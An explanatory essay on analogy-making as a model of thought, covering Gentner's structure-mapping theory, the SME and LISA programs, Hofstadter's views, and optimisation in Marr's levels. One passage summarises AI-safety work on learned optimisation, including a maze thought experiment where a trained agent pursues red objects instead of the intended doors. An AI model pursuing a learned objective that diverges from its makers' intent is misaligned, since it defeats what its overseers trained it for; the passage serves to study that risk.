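# Analogy-making as the mechanism of thought, and the case for and against modelling intelligence as optimisation

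## What is an analogy, and what is optimisation?

Analogy-making is seeing one situation in terms of another because the two share a pattern of relations. Optimisation is the search, among a set of options, for one that scores well on some measure. One tradition in cognitive science treats thinking as largely analogy-making, and its best-known advocate, Douglas Hofstadter, calls analogy the core of cognition. Economists and many researchers in artificial intelligence have more often described an intelligent agent as one that picks whatever action best serves its objective. Whether these two accounts conflict depends a good deal on what each side means by its central term, and "optimisation" in particular covers several different claims.

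### Analogy

In the analogy "a hand is to a glove as a foot is to a sock", hand and glove form the base, the familiar situation that the analogy draws on, and foot and sock form the target, the situation it is applied to. The glossary of *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) describes the base as typically the more familiar or concrete of the two, so someone who knew socks but had never seen a glove would use foot and sock as the base. The mapping is the set of correspondences between the two situations, which here pairs hand with foot and glove with sock. It is based on a shared relation, since the glove covers the hand and the sock covers the foot. The glove may be leather and the sock woollen, but these are attributes, or properties of a single object, and the mismatch between them doesn't weaken the analogy.

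Most of this vocabulary comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness between systems of relations. Two sets of things are analogous when their members are related to one another in the same ways, whether or not the members themselves are alike. Her original paper, *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), gives a formal test that tells relations from attributes by the number of arguments, which are the things a statement is about. LEATHER(glove) is an attribute because it has one argument, and COVERS(glove, hand) is a relation because it has two.

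The test is hard to apply to a word like "large". It seems to be an attribute, but it implies a comparison with the usual size for that kind of thing, since a large mouse is still smaller than any star. Gentner counts as relations only the links between objects inside the situation under discussion. She therefore treats "the sun is larger than a planet" as a relation within the solar system, but "the sun is larger than a typical star" as an attribute of the sun. She adds that the notation should follow the way people construe a situation, although logic alone would allow others. An analogy therefore always holds between two representations, meaning the descriptions of the situations that a person or program is working with, and a different description of the same scene may yield a different analogy or none.

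An analogy depends on shared relations rather than on how many features two things have in common. The analogy 3:6::2:4 holds because the second number in each pair is twice the first, and 3:6::200:400 is exactly as good, although by most accounts 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Gentner and Markman (1997) give an example where counting common features is misleading. In 1:3::3:9, the number 3 appears in both pairs, but the analogy requires matching 1 with 3 and 3 with 9, rather than 3 with itself.

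Analogies also produce guesses. Someone who thinks of an electric circuit as a kind of plumbing, and knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through, may suppose that a thin wire lets less current through. Gentner calls such a guess a candidate inference. This one is right, but others will be wrong. Gentner and Markman regard such errors as unavoidable, because any process that can reach new truths this way can also reach new falsehoods. Someone has to check each inference against the facts of the target.

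### Similarity, metaphor and categorisation

In everyday speech, people use "like" for several kinds of comparison. Gentner distinguishes them by what the two things compared have in common, using examples about the sun.

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
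| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Analogy and literal similarity differ in degree. "A hand is to a glove as a foot is to a sock" is partly a literal similarity, since hands resemble feet and gloves and socks are both clothing. "A hand is to a glove as a letter is to an envelope" is a purer analogy based on the same relation. Gentner and Markman report that people, especially novices, notice overall similarity much more easily than similarity in relations alone.

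A metaphor is a way of speaking, and the comparison behind it may rest on a shared relation or a shared attribute. The poet A. E. Housman said that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat. This metaphor is an analogy because it carries over the relation between the dog and its prey, rather than any attribute of the dog. Calling a tall woman a giraffe, by contrast, carries over only one attribute, height.

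Categorising a thing means placing it under a heading, such as "sock". On the usual psychological account, a person does this by judging how similar the thing is to a stored summary of the category or to remembered examples. An analogy, in ordinary usage, compares two particular situations and needs no heading that covers both. But this distinction is also blurry. "The atom is a central-force system" places the atom under a heading, yet it supports nearly the same conclusions as "the atom is like the solar system". Gentner calls the first an abstraction. For her, the only difference is that the solar system has particular features, such as a yellow sun, which the listener must disregard. Hofstadter goes further and treats all categorisation as analogy-making.

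### Optimisation

Suppose a driver wants to take the shortest of three roads to a railway station, which are 5, 7 and 9 kilometres long. The objective function is the rule that gives each road a score, which here is its length. Optimisation is finding the road with the lowest score.

The general form, as Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write it, is:

minimise f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and gᵢ(x) = 0 for i = 1, …, p.

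The variable x stands for the choice to be made, f₀ is the objective function, and the fᵢ and gᵢ are constraints, which rule some choices out. For the driver, x is one of the three roads and f₀(x) is its length. If the driver has a 12-tonne lorry and the shortest road crosses a bridge with a 10-tonne limit, the constraint "weight minus limit must not exceed zero" gives 12 − 10 = 2 for that road and excludes it, so the 7-kilometre road becomes the best. If the driver cares about minutes instead of kilometres, and the longest road is a motorway, the answer may change again, even though the roads are the same.

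With three roads, one can check them all, but most problems of practical interest are too large for that. Boyd and Vandenberghe say that in general one cannot solve an optimisation problem exactly. Methods that guarantee the best answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Local methods are faster. They start from a guess and look for the best point near it, but they give no information about how far that point falls short of the best overall. Engineers train neural networks with local methods. An optimised system may therefore be far from optimal, and arguments about intelligence sometimes treat "optimised" as if it meant "optimal".

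Optimisation is appealing because the user can say what is wanted and leave an algorithm to find it. But the user has to supply the options and the score. Before the driver's problem can be written down, someone has to see the errand as a choice between roads, rather than as a reason to telephone or take the bus. Much of the disagreement over optimisation as a model of mind starts from the need for this earlier step.

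### Three claims under one word

When people say that an intelligent system optimises, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean training optimisation, in which the system's makers, before anyone uses it, run a learning algorithm that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score. For a large language model, a program that produces text, the main score is how well it predicts the next word or piece of a word.

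They may mean run-time search, in which the system compares options against an objective while solving a problem. For example, a satellite navigation device works through possible routes and keeps the shortest.

People who call a system an optimiser may mean only that it behaves as if it were maximising something, without making any claim about its computation. The classic example is Milton Friedman's expert billiard player, from a 1953 passage reproduced on the website Evonomics. We can predict the player's shots by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls and calculates with them very quickly. Friedman did not believe that players do this, but he argued that they would not be experts unless they somehow reached much the same result. He made the same argument about firms maximising profit.

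None of these claims implies the others. A route-finder written by hand can search at run time without any training. A network trained to label photographs need not compare options against an objective when it labels one. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out that the currents in an electrical circuit flow so as to minimise total power, though nobody trained the circuit and it doesn't compare options. They also list economic agents and reproducing organisms among the things one can model as optimisers. They call these models, except the circuit, "very crude", but observe that they often work very well.

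AI safety researchers have had particular reason to distinguish the claims. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective function represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser by this definition. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap. Behaviour alone can therefore never establish that a system searches at run time; one has to know how it works internally.

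Hubinger and colleagues also show how the objectives can differ. In a thought experiment, a learning algorithm rewards an agent for reaching the doors in a maze, and during training all the doors are red. The agent may learn a search procedure that aims for red things. In the training mazes, nobody could distinguish this from aiming for doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go straight to the red objects instead of the doors.

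As-if optimisation is the weakest of the three claims, and without some restriction it is empty, because any behaviour maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Even a bottle cap is an optimiser in this sense. The description is useful only when the objective is simpler than the behaviour and predicts what the system will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed.

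### What is computed, how, and in what

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a distinction that helps settle whether an account in terms of analogy and one in terms of optimisation can both be true. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), he argues that fully understanding any machine that processes information requires answers at three levels, which he illustrates with a supermarket cash register.

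The top level, the computational level, concerns what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because addition meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. These conditions provably define addition. The next level down, the algorithmic level, concerns the representation and the procedure. The machine might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. With Roman numerals it would need a different procedure, though the total would be the same. The lowest level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's circuits, and two engineers once used a children's wooden construction set to build a machine that plays noughts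 and crosses.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so an answer at one level leaves many possible answers at the next. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies this to decisions. If a person reliably chooses the option with the highest expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, they might be calculating those averages. Or they might be imagining a handful of outcomes and averaging those, or using a rule of thumb such as choosing the option that has the highest payoff if the most likely thing happens.

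The same goes for the driver. Suppose she takes the 5-kilometre road because today's errand reminds her of last week's, when that road served her well. She can correctly be described as minimising distance at the computational level and reasoning by analogy at the algorithmic level, but she did not compare the three lengths when she set out. An as-if account of optimisation is therefore compatible with an account of thought as analogy, while run-time search competes with it as an explanation of the same decision.

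Training optimisation is harder to place among Marr's levels, because one could be analysing either the learning process or the trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier work applied the levels to the learning process, which puts the learning algorithm at the middle level, while newer methods let researchers study the representations and algorithms that the trained network itself uses. Knowing the learning algorithm does not reveal the algorithms the network uses, but analysing training can still help predict the network's behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can predict from the training objective alone that a language model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in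 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This result comes from a single, now old, model, and it does not show what procedure the network follows when it counts. Evidence of this kind also could not show whether a network that solves analogies does so by mapping relations.

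Marr's scheme may not be enough to reconcile the two accounts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers of science reject the idea of independent levels and want a single account of how the parts of a system produce what it does. Even if the levels are independent, anyone who says that people optimise by means of analogy needs to show that analogy gets them near the optimum. Evidence on this is possible in principle because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in quite different ways under strain. For example, if the short road closes overnight and the radio reports it, a driver who compares routes afresh will take the next shortest, while one who merely repeats last week's successful route may drive to the closed road.

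The dispute is over where an explanation of intelligence should start. Some researchers start with analogy, because they think the hard part of thinking is finding a description under which a new situation resembles something familiar, and that choosing among options comes afterwards. Others start with the objective being optimised, because they value descriptions for how well they serve it.

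## How is one situation mapped onto another?

Any two situations can be mapped onto each other in many ways, most of them useless, so a theory of analogy has to explain why people settle on the mappings they do. Gentner's structure-mapping theory is the most influential attempt. Two computer models, the structure-mapping engine and LISA, implement its principles. Parsons and Davies (2022) identify the theory as what LISA shares with Companion, a larger system built around the engine.

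### The solar system and the atom

Gentner built on the principle that analogies carry over relations rather than attributes. She proposed that people favour relations that belong to a connected system, and called this preference the systematicity principle. It depends on higher-order relations, which link statements rather than objects. COLLIDE(x, y) is first-order because it links two objects. CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] is second-order because it links two statements, making one event the cause of the other.

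Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Suppose a student knows some astronomy and pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. The rules then sort the student's knowledge as follows.

| Solar system | Atom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| YELLOW(sun) | – | Dropped, as an attribute |
| HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) | – | Dropped, as an isolated relation |
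| DISTANCE(sun, planet) | DISTANCE(nucleus, electron) | Kept |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) | Kept |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) | MORE MASSIVE THAN(nucleus, electron) | Kept |
| REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) | REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus) | Kept |
| CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)] | CAUSE[ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus)] | Carried across as an inference |

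HOTTER THAN and MORE MASSIVE THAN have the same form, so form can't explain why only MORE MASSIVE THAN survives. Gentner argues that this is because the four surviving relations depend on one another. If the attraction between the sun and a planet weakened, the distance between them would grow. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. HOTTER THAN isn't connected to the other relations in this way.

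The physics makes the dependence exact. For the sun and a planet,

F = G·mₛ·mₚ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ,

where F is the gravitational force, G the gravitational constant, R the distance, and m and a the mass and acceleration of each body. The same force acts on both, so the lighter body accelerates more and does most of the moving. In the atom, electric charges take the place of the masses in the formula for the force, but force still equals mass times acceleration, and the light electron moves around the heavy nucleus. Temperature appears in neither set of equations. Gentner doesn't assume that the student knows the equations, only that the student has some sense, however vague, that force, mass and motion go together.

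The student learns something new from the last row of the table. Having heard that the nucleus attracts the electron and that the electron revolves around it, the student can infer that the attraction causes the revolving. This inference is only as reliable as the picture of electrons circling like planets, which physicists have since abandoned.

Gentner intended the rules to depend on the form of a description, not its content. Her analogy "heat is like water" is used to explain how a warm house loses heat in winter. A listener might know that a vessel of water has a lid on top, and also that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The puncture is clearly more useful for understanding the house. Systematicity selects it because CAUSE is a higher-level relation that connects other statements, while the description of the vessel and its lid has no such relation. Gentner did not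 want a rule that favours causes specifically, because she thought it would limit analogy too much, since a mathematical analogy may involve no causes. She also did not want a rule that selects whatever is appropriate, because people also understand analogies that convey something inappropriate.

The rule's weakness is that somebody has to write the description with CAUSE at the top. Gentner says, plausibly, that people will usually represent causal knowledge in this nested way, but the rule's success still depends partly on how the knowledge was laid out beforehand.

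### The structure-mapping engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program, SME, that implements the theory. SME takes two descriptions written as statements like those above and builds every mapping that satisfies two consistency rules.

An example from Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrates parallel connectivity and one-to-one correspondence: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Parallel connectivity requires that if two relations correspond, the things in matching roles correspond too. Matching the two chases therefore pairs Fido with Fluffy, as the chasers, and Fluffy with Squeaky, as the chased. One-to-one correspondence allows each item at most one partner, so Fluffy in the first sentence cannot also be paired with Fluffy in the second, although they are the same animal.

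The standard demonstration compares a flow of water with a flow of heat. In the base, a pipe connects a large beaker of water to a small vial. In the target, a metal bar connects a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube. SME receives these statements about the water:

- CAUSE[GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)]
- GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial))
- LIQUID(water) and FLAT-TOP(water)

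and these about the heat:

- GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube))
- FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
- LIQUID(coffee) and FLAT-TOP(coffee)

The program's initial description of the heat contains no CAUSE relation. It includes the facts that the coffee is warmer than the ice cube and that heat flows between them, but nothing that connects these facts.

**Local matches.** SME first pairs off statements without checking that the pairs are consistent with one another. Relations must be identical to match, so GREATER can match only GREATER. Different measured quantities, such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE, may match if they occupy the same place in matching statements. Objects match only when they fill the same role in matching statements, so SME never pairs the beaker with the heat. Falkenhainer and colleagues ran this example with a set of rules that also lets attributes match,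 which better shows how matches compete. This produced 14 local matches, which cannot all be right because the GREATER statement about temperature matches both the one about pressure and the one about diameter, and the water matches both the heat and the coffee.

**Consistency and merging.** SME next groups each match between whole statements into a cluster with all the matches beneath it that parallel connectivity requires. This example has five clusters, for pressure, diameter, flow, liquid and flat top. The program merges clusters in two rounds, starting with those whose base statements fall under a common higher-order statement. Pressure and flow both fall under CAUSE, so they merge. The second round merges any other compatible clusters, which joins liquid to flat top. Pressure and diameter can't merge because both match the same temperature statement. This leaves three global mappings.

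| Global mapping | Matched pairs | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and flow | The two GREATER statements; beaker's pressure and coffee's temperature; vial's pressure and ice cube's temperature; the two FLOW statements; beaker and coffee; vial and ice cube; water and heat; pipe and bar | 8 | 5.99 |
| Diameter | The two GREATER statements; beaker's diameter and coffee's temperature; vial's diameter and ice cube's temperature; beaker and coffee; vial and ice cube | 5 | 3.94 |
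| Surface properties | The two LIQUID statements; the two FLAT-TOP statements; water and coffee | 3 | 2.44 |

The pair counts add up to 16 because two of the 14 matches, beaker with coffee and vial with ice cube, each belong to two mappings.

SME gives each match a score between 0 and 1, and a mapping's score is the sum of its matches' scores. The match between the two GREATER statements gets 0.5 because the relation is the same and 0.3 because the statements have the same depth of nesting. SME combines such values by subtracting each from 1, multiplying the results, and subtracting the product from 1, which gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65. Each match also passes 80% of its score down to the matches beneath it, so the pairing of the beaker's pressure with the coffee's temperature receives 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. That pairing also gets 0.4 because the beaker and the coffee are the kinds of thing that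 can match, and its final score is 1 − (0.48 × 0.6) = 0.712. The pairing of beaker with coffee receives support from the pressure, diameter and flow matches, and reaches 0.93.

SME measures systematicity through this trickling down, since a pair of objects at the bottom of a large shared structure receives support from everything above it. But the scores alone don't explain why SME chose pressure over diameter in this example. Pressure and diameter occupy identical places in the notation, so if SME had merged flow with diameter, that mapping would also have scored 5.99. SME didn't merge them because CAUSE had already joined flow to pressure in the description of the water.

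**Candidate inferences.** Finally, SME looks for statements in the base that connect to the winning mapping but have no counterpart in the target. CAUSE is the only one. The program copies it across, replacing each item by its partner, and obtains

CAUSE[GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)].

In words, the heat flows because the coffee is warmer than the ice cube. If the target description had also lacked the FLOW statement, SME would have inferred it, using placeholders for the substance that flows and the thing it flows through. Falkenhainer and colleagues leave other programs to check such conjectures.

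They also observe that a different interest would call for a different mapping. Someone explaining why a metal ball-bearing and a marble of equal mass hold different amounts of heat at the same temperature would want the mapping to include diameter, because a wider vessel holds more water. SME would find that mapping if its input described the situation that way. Critics have objected that the people who write the input do much of the thinking. Gentner and Forbus reply that for the past two decades other programs have computed most of SME's descriptions from language, sketches or images.

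The exhaustive search is slowest when both descriptions are flat lists that repeat one predicate. The number of mappings then grows as the factorial of the number of items, so two lists of ten items allow 3,628,800 mappings. Deeply connected descriptions are much easier because the consistency rules eliminate most combinations early. Later versions of SME don't build every mapping, but start from the highest-scoring cluster and add others that are compatible with it. This is fast enough for realistic descriptions but does not guarantee finding the best mapping.

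### LISA and the limits of working memory

SME manipulates symbols and has all of both descriptions available at once. In *Distributed Representations of Structure*, Hummel and Holyoak (1997) designed LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies) to be closer to a network of neurons while still respecting structure. In LISA, an object or a role is a pattern of activity spread over many simple units that stand for aspects of meaning. A dog and a cat would share the units for being animals and being pets, but differ in others. Because similar things have overlapping patterns, LISA can match "chase" with "pursue" without anyone declaring them to be the same relation.

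Representing who did what is difficult because "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Fido" involve the same animals and the same two roles, chaser and chased. If the units for these were simply switched on, both sentences would have the same representation. LISA distinguishes them by timing, a method Hummel and Holyoak call synchrony of firing in *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*. For "Fido chased Fluffy", the units for Fido fire in step with those for the chaser. A moment later, the units for Fluffy fire in step with those for the chased, and the two pairs keep alternating. For "Fluffy chased Fido", the units for Fluffy fire with those for the chaser, and the units for Fido fire with those for the chased.

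LISA finds a mapping by letting activity in one situation excite the other. When Fido and the chaser role fire together, the pattern for chasing excites whatever fills that role in the second situation, which is Fluffy in "Fluffy chased Squeaky". Units that are active at the same moment become linked, so the model records that Fido corresponds to Fluffy. When the chased role fires, Fluffy in the first situation becomes linked to Squeaky in the same way.

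However, timing can keep only a few pairs apart. With too many, their bursts of firing begin to overlap, and the pattern of firing no longer shows which object fills which role. This gives LISA a limited working memory. If it has room for four pairs, for example, MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) and REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) fill it with two roles each, so LISA has to process ATTRACTS later. Links formed in the first batch then influence how the model treats the next. LISA may produce a poor mapping if it processes the statements that would have revealed a better one late, or never processes them together. SME has no such limit, and its original version would return the same mappings whatever the order of the statements.

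### How well the predictions hold

Structure-mapping theory predicts that people interpreting an analogy will talk mostly about relations. In an early test, Gentner asked people to write out what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. Judges who did not know the theory then classified each assertion as an attribute or a relation. Relations outnumbered attributes in these interpretations, but not when the same people simply described the objects, so the result was not just a general habit of talking about relations. People also gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most relational information.

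Systematicity predicts more sharply which relations people choose. Gentner and Forbus cite experiments by Clement and Gentner (1991) in which people decided what to include in an analogy by whether it belonged to a system of relations shared by both situations. Other experiments found that people prefer to draw inferences from the more systematic situation to the less systematic one. Children seem to acquire the preference with age. Falkenhainer and colleagues report that a systematic base helped eight-year-olds with difficult mappings but not five-year-olds.

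The consistency rules also have experimental support, some of it from LISA's own designers. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) cite experiments by Krawczyk, Holyoak and Hummel among the evidence that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across a wide range of mental processes. Theorists still disagree about how strict the rules are. Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard, who built a program called ACME, treated one-to-one correspondence as a preference that similarity of meaning or the thinker's purpose can outweigh. In Gentner's account, purpose does not affect the matching itself but determines afterwards whether an analogy is useful.

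This evidence does little to distinguish SME from LISA, because both favour mappings that preserve relational structure. In Marr's terms, the two models give largely the same account of what people compute but different accounts of the algorithm, so experiments that interrupt or strain the process are the informative ones.

According to Gentner and Forbus, LISA first selects a structure in one situation and then projects it onto the other, while SME begins by aligning the two and gives neither priority. "Some salesmen are bulldozers" makes sense and "some bulldozers are salesmen" does not, which seems to favour projection from the start. But in Wolff and Gentner (2011), people who had to respond within 500 milliseconds judged forward and reversed metaphors equally comprehensible, though they could already tell both from nonsense and from literally true statements. By 1,600 milliseconds, they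 strongly preferred the forward version. Gentner and Forbus take this to show that alignment comes first and inference later, as in SME. The result does count against immediate one-way projection, but it is weaker evidence for structural alignment in particular, because a quick sense that salesmen and bulldozers have something in common would also work equally well in both directions.

Experiments on memory load favour LISA over SME. People who are short of time, or who have to keep a word in mind while they reason, more often match objects that resemble each other and miss the relations. LISA predicts this because its working memory has limited room for roles and their fillers. SME can explain the finding only with an added account of how people run out of capacity. However, the finding doesn't show that neurons bind roles to fillers by firing together, because any model with a small enough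 working memory might make the same prediction.

SME's supporters can point to a wider range of tasks. CogSketch, a program that turns drawings into relational descriptions and compares them with SME, scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the figure that completes a visual pattern. Gentner and Forbus regard this as evidence of humanlike performance. The result shows that structural comparison can produce a respectable human score when given suitable descriptions, but a program could reach the same score by a very different method.

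### Structure-mapping and language technology

Language technology researchers have used analogies mainly as test questions. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, argue that the best-known English test sets reveal little about relational reasoning, because they consist largely of grammatical patterns such as "member is to members as fact is to facts". Given "try" and "trying", anyone can turn the invented verb "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means.

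Petersen and colleagues want the field to adopt more of the psychological theory, including steps that come before and after mapping. One of these is re-representation, altering a description so that a match becomes possible. A person may turn "the planet is smaller than the sun" into "the sun is larger than the planet", or treat the eight planets as a group when comparing them with an atom's electrons. Petersen and colleagues suggest that such ideas could help language systems that rely too heavily on similarity between the things a text mentions. They propose this as a direction for research and report no system that improved as a result.

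Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, tried to measure how closely various systems follow psychological theory. They drew up six principles and scored each system 1 or 0 on each. Four principles come from structure-mapping: one-to-one correspondence, parallel connectivity, systematicity and inference. The other two come from a rival theory of metaphor, in which "my lawyer is a shark" places the lawyer in a category of vicious beings. Systematicity and categorisation each had a weight of 0.3, and the other four had 0.1 each. SME met the four structure-mapping principles and scored 0.6. Large language models met only inference and scored 0.1.

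These numbers reflect Donvito and Lieto's judgement more than any measurement. SME was bound to do well on principles that its designers built into it. Donvito and Lieto gave the language models a 0 for systematicity, although they describe the evidence as unsettled. A 1 would have raised the models' score to 0.4. The evidence also concerns GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are no longer recent.

Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative models can process analogies without a symbolic component. Some researchers have combined neural and symbolic methods. Liang and colleagues calculated SME's structural scores using vector embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words. Nakos and Forbus used large language models to help a symbolic system learn by reading.

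## Why do some researchers call analogy the core of thought?

Structure-mapping theory explains how people work out a comparison between two descriptions that somebody has already set side by side, such as those of the atom and the solar system. Douglas Hofstadter is more interested in comparisons that nobody proposes. He believes that people make an analogy every time they recognise an object, find a word or are reminded of something, usually without noticing. In "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", a 2001 essay in *Presidential Lectures*, he claims that "analogy is everything, or very nearly so". Hofstadter and the French psychologist Emmanuel Sander defend the same thesis at book length in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013).

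Hofstadter's argument begins with recognition. When someone looks at a pond and thinks "duck", the eyes take in millions of points of light and the mind comes up with a category. The bird is not identical to any duck the person has seen before, so the mind has to ignore some differences to match it to a memory. Hofstadter calls this inexact matching analogy-making, and asks how anyone could deny that it is. If he is right, all recognition is analogy-making. He adds that a concept is just a bundle of such analogies, and that thinking consists of moving from one concept to the next by making more analogies.

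He applies the same reasoning to things that nobody can literally see. Someone reading a newspaper article about one group violently driving another out of a region may think of the phrase "ethnic cleansing", though the article doesn't contain it. The same thought could have come from hearing the article or reading it in Braille. Hofstadter calls this high-level perception, which means recognising a situation as an instance of an abstract category. His research group at Indiana University thinks that it differs only in degree from ordinary seeing. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* describes a smooth scale that runs from seeing the colour red, through recognising a mess in the back of a car and a mess in a friend's love life, to recognising the irony of a surgeon dying of the disease she had so often cured.

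Recognition matters because people use it to decide what to do. Someone who steps into a lift in an unfamiliar building has never seen its buttons before, but presses the right one with about the right force and expects the lift to move. Hofstadter and Sander point out that this depends on experience with thousands of other buttons. In Gentner's terms, the old buttons are the base, the new one is the target, and "pressing this will move the lift" is a candidate inference.

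### The many shadows

Hofstadter uses the word "shadow" to show what he means by a bundle of analogies. English distinguishes shadow from shade, since cattle on a hot day look for shade and not for shadow, but many languages do not. The desert east of the Cascade mountains in Oregon lies in their "rain shadow". Hofstadter suggests "snow shadow" for the green circle under a tree after a snowfall. He also finds a kind of shadow in a population that has lost many people in a war, because fewer births follow for decades. These uses share a pattern of relations.

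| Kind of shadow | What flows | What blocks it | What remains beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shadow | Light | A person's body | A dark patch on the ground |
| Rain shadow | Rain | A mountain range | A desert |
| Snow shadow | Snow | A tree | A patch of green |
| Population shadow | Births, over the years | The deaths of earlier generations | Unusually small generations |

Other uses fit the pattern less well. A girl who joins her school swimming team may be "in the shadow of her mother", an Olympic swimmer. Perhaps the mother blocks attention that would otherwise reach her daughter. A man who has recovered from cancer may feel "out of the shadow" of his illness, but it is hard to say what flow the illness blocked. The likeness seems to be between darkness and fear. No single definition covers all these cases, but each resembles some of the others. This is good evidence for Hofstadter's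 view that the concept has blurred edges and was extended by analogy to the uses it has now.

It is weaker evidence about what happens in a speaker's head. Hofstadter holds that every word in use is one side of an analogy that the speaker is making at that moment. But a geography student may learn "rain shadow" as a technical term and use it for years without thinking about light. Hofstadter could reply that the student still has to match this desert to deserts behind other mountains. The student does, but that comparison is much closer than the one between rain and light, and most psychologists would call it ordinary similarity.

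### Chunking

An experienced chess player sees a few groups of pieces, each with a strategic meaning, where a beginner sees some thirty separate pieces. The experienced player can therefore choose a good move almost at once and remember the position for a long time. Joining small concepts into larger ones in this way is called chunking. Hofstadter believes that everyone does it throughout life, grouping events as the chess player groups pieces.

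Hofstadter uses chunking to explain why people remember nothing from when they were babies. A baby's concepts are too small to take in a whole event, so the baby has no event to store. He also uses chunking to explain why the years seem to go faster as people get older. In his account, an adult divides a year into fewer and larger pieces than a child does. He offers both explanations as hunches. The chess findings are well established, but they don't show that chunking causes either effect.

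Chunking matters to the thesis because it lets a category be much larger than a word. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and declares that they were sour. Someone who knows the fable can recognise "sour grapes" when a colleague who missed a promotion says the job sounded dull. For Hofstadter and Sander, "sour grapes" names a category just as "bottlecap" does. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition goes further and counts the memory of a single event as a concept, no different in kind from one built from a hundred similar events.

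People can use such categories without being able to define them. The Brooklyn Rail's favourable review of *Surfaces and Essences* quotes the book's comparison of "spill the beans" with "let the cat out of the bag". Both mean revealing a secret, but a gang member who tells the police about a planned crime has spilled the beans, while a couple who tell friends about a pregnancy earlier than they had agreed have let the cat out of the bag. Hofstadter and Sander accept that some native speakers might disagree about these cases, but say that usually only one of the phrases comes to mind.

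Slips of the tongue suggest that stock phrases compete to describe a situation. Hofstadter collects blends such as "we'll pull no stops unturned", which combines "pull out all the stops" with "leave no stone unturned". The speaker's situation must have brought both phrases to mind at once. This is evidence that people label whole situations quickly and unconsciously, but it doesn't show that they do so by matching relations. The phrases might also compete because the speaker had often heard them in similar contexts.

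### The central cognitive loop

Some of the largest chunks have no name. Hofstadter once spent an hour or two at the end of a long pier in the Danish village of Frederikssund, hoping a friend who was due by train would spot him. He could have walked around the village until they met, but the pier was more romantic. Some fifteen years later, he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. After dozens of obvious attempts, he was excited to think of starting with "kn", with a silent k. Just as he realised this probably wouldn't work either, the memory of the pier came back to him, though he hadn't thought of it for many years.

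The two episodes have almost nothing in common on the surface. In each, however, there was a dull way of searching and a more romantic one, and the romantic one was failing. Hofstadter thinks that such remindings drive thought, and he describes a cycle that he calls the central cognitive loop:

1. Something in the present situation activates an item in long-term memory. The item may be a word, a proverb or an event like the wait on the pier.
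2. The item enters short-term memory as a single unit.
3. The person unpacks part of it. The pier memory contains the letters that arranged the meeting, the overnight drive from Stockholm, the friend's train journey and the streets of the village. What comes out depends on what else the person has been thinking about, so the same memory unpacks differently on different occasions.
4. The person perceives the unpacked pieces afresh, as an instance of something. This activates another item in long-term memory, and the cycle starts again.

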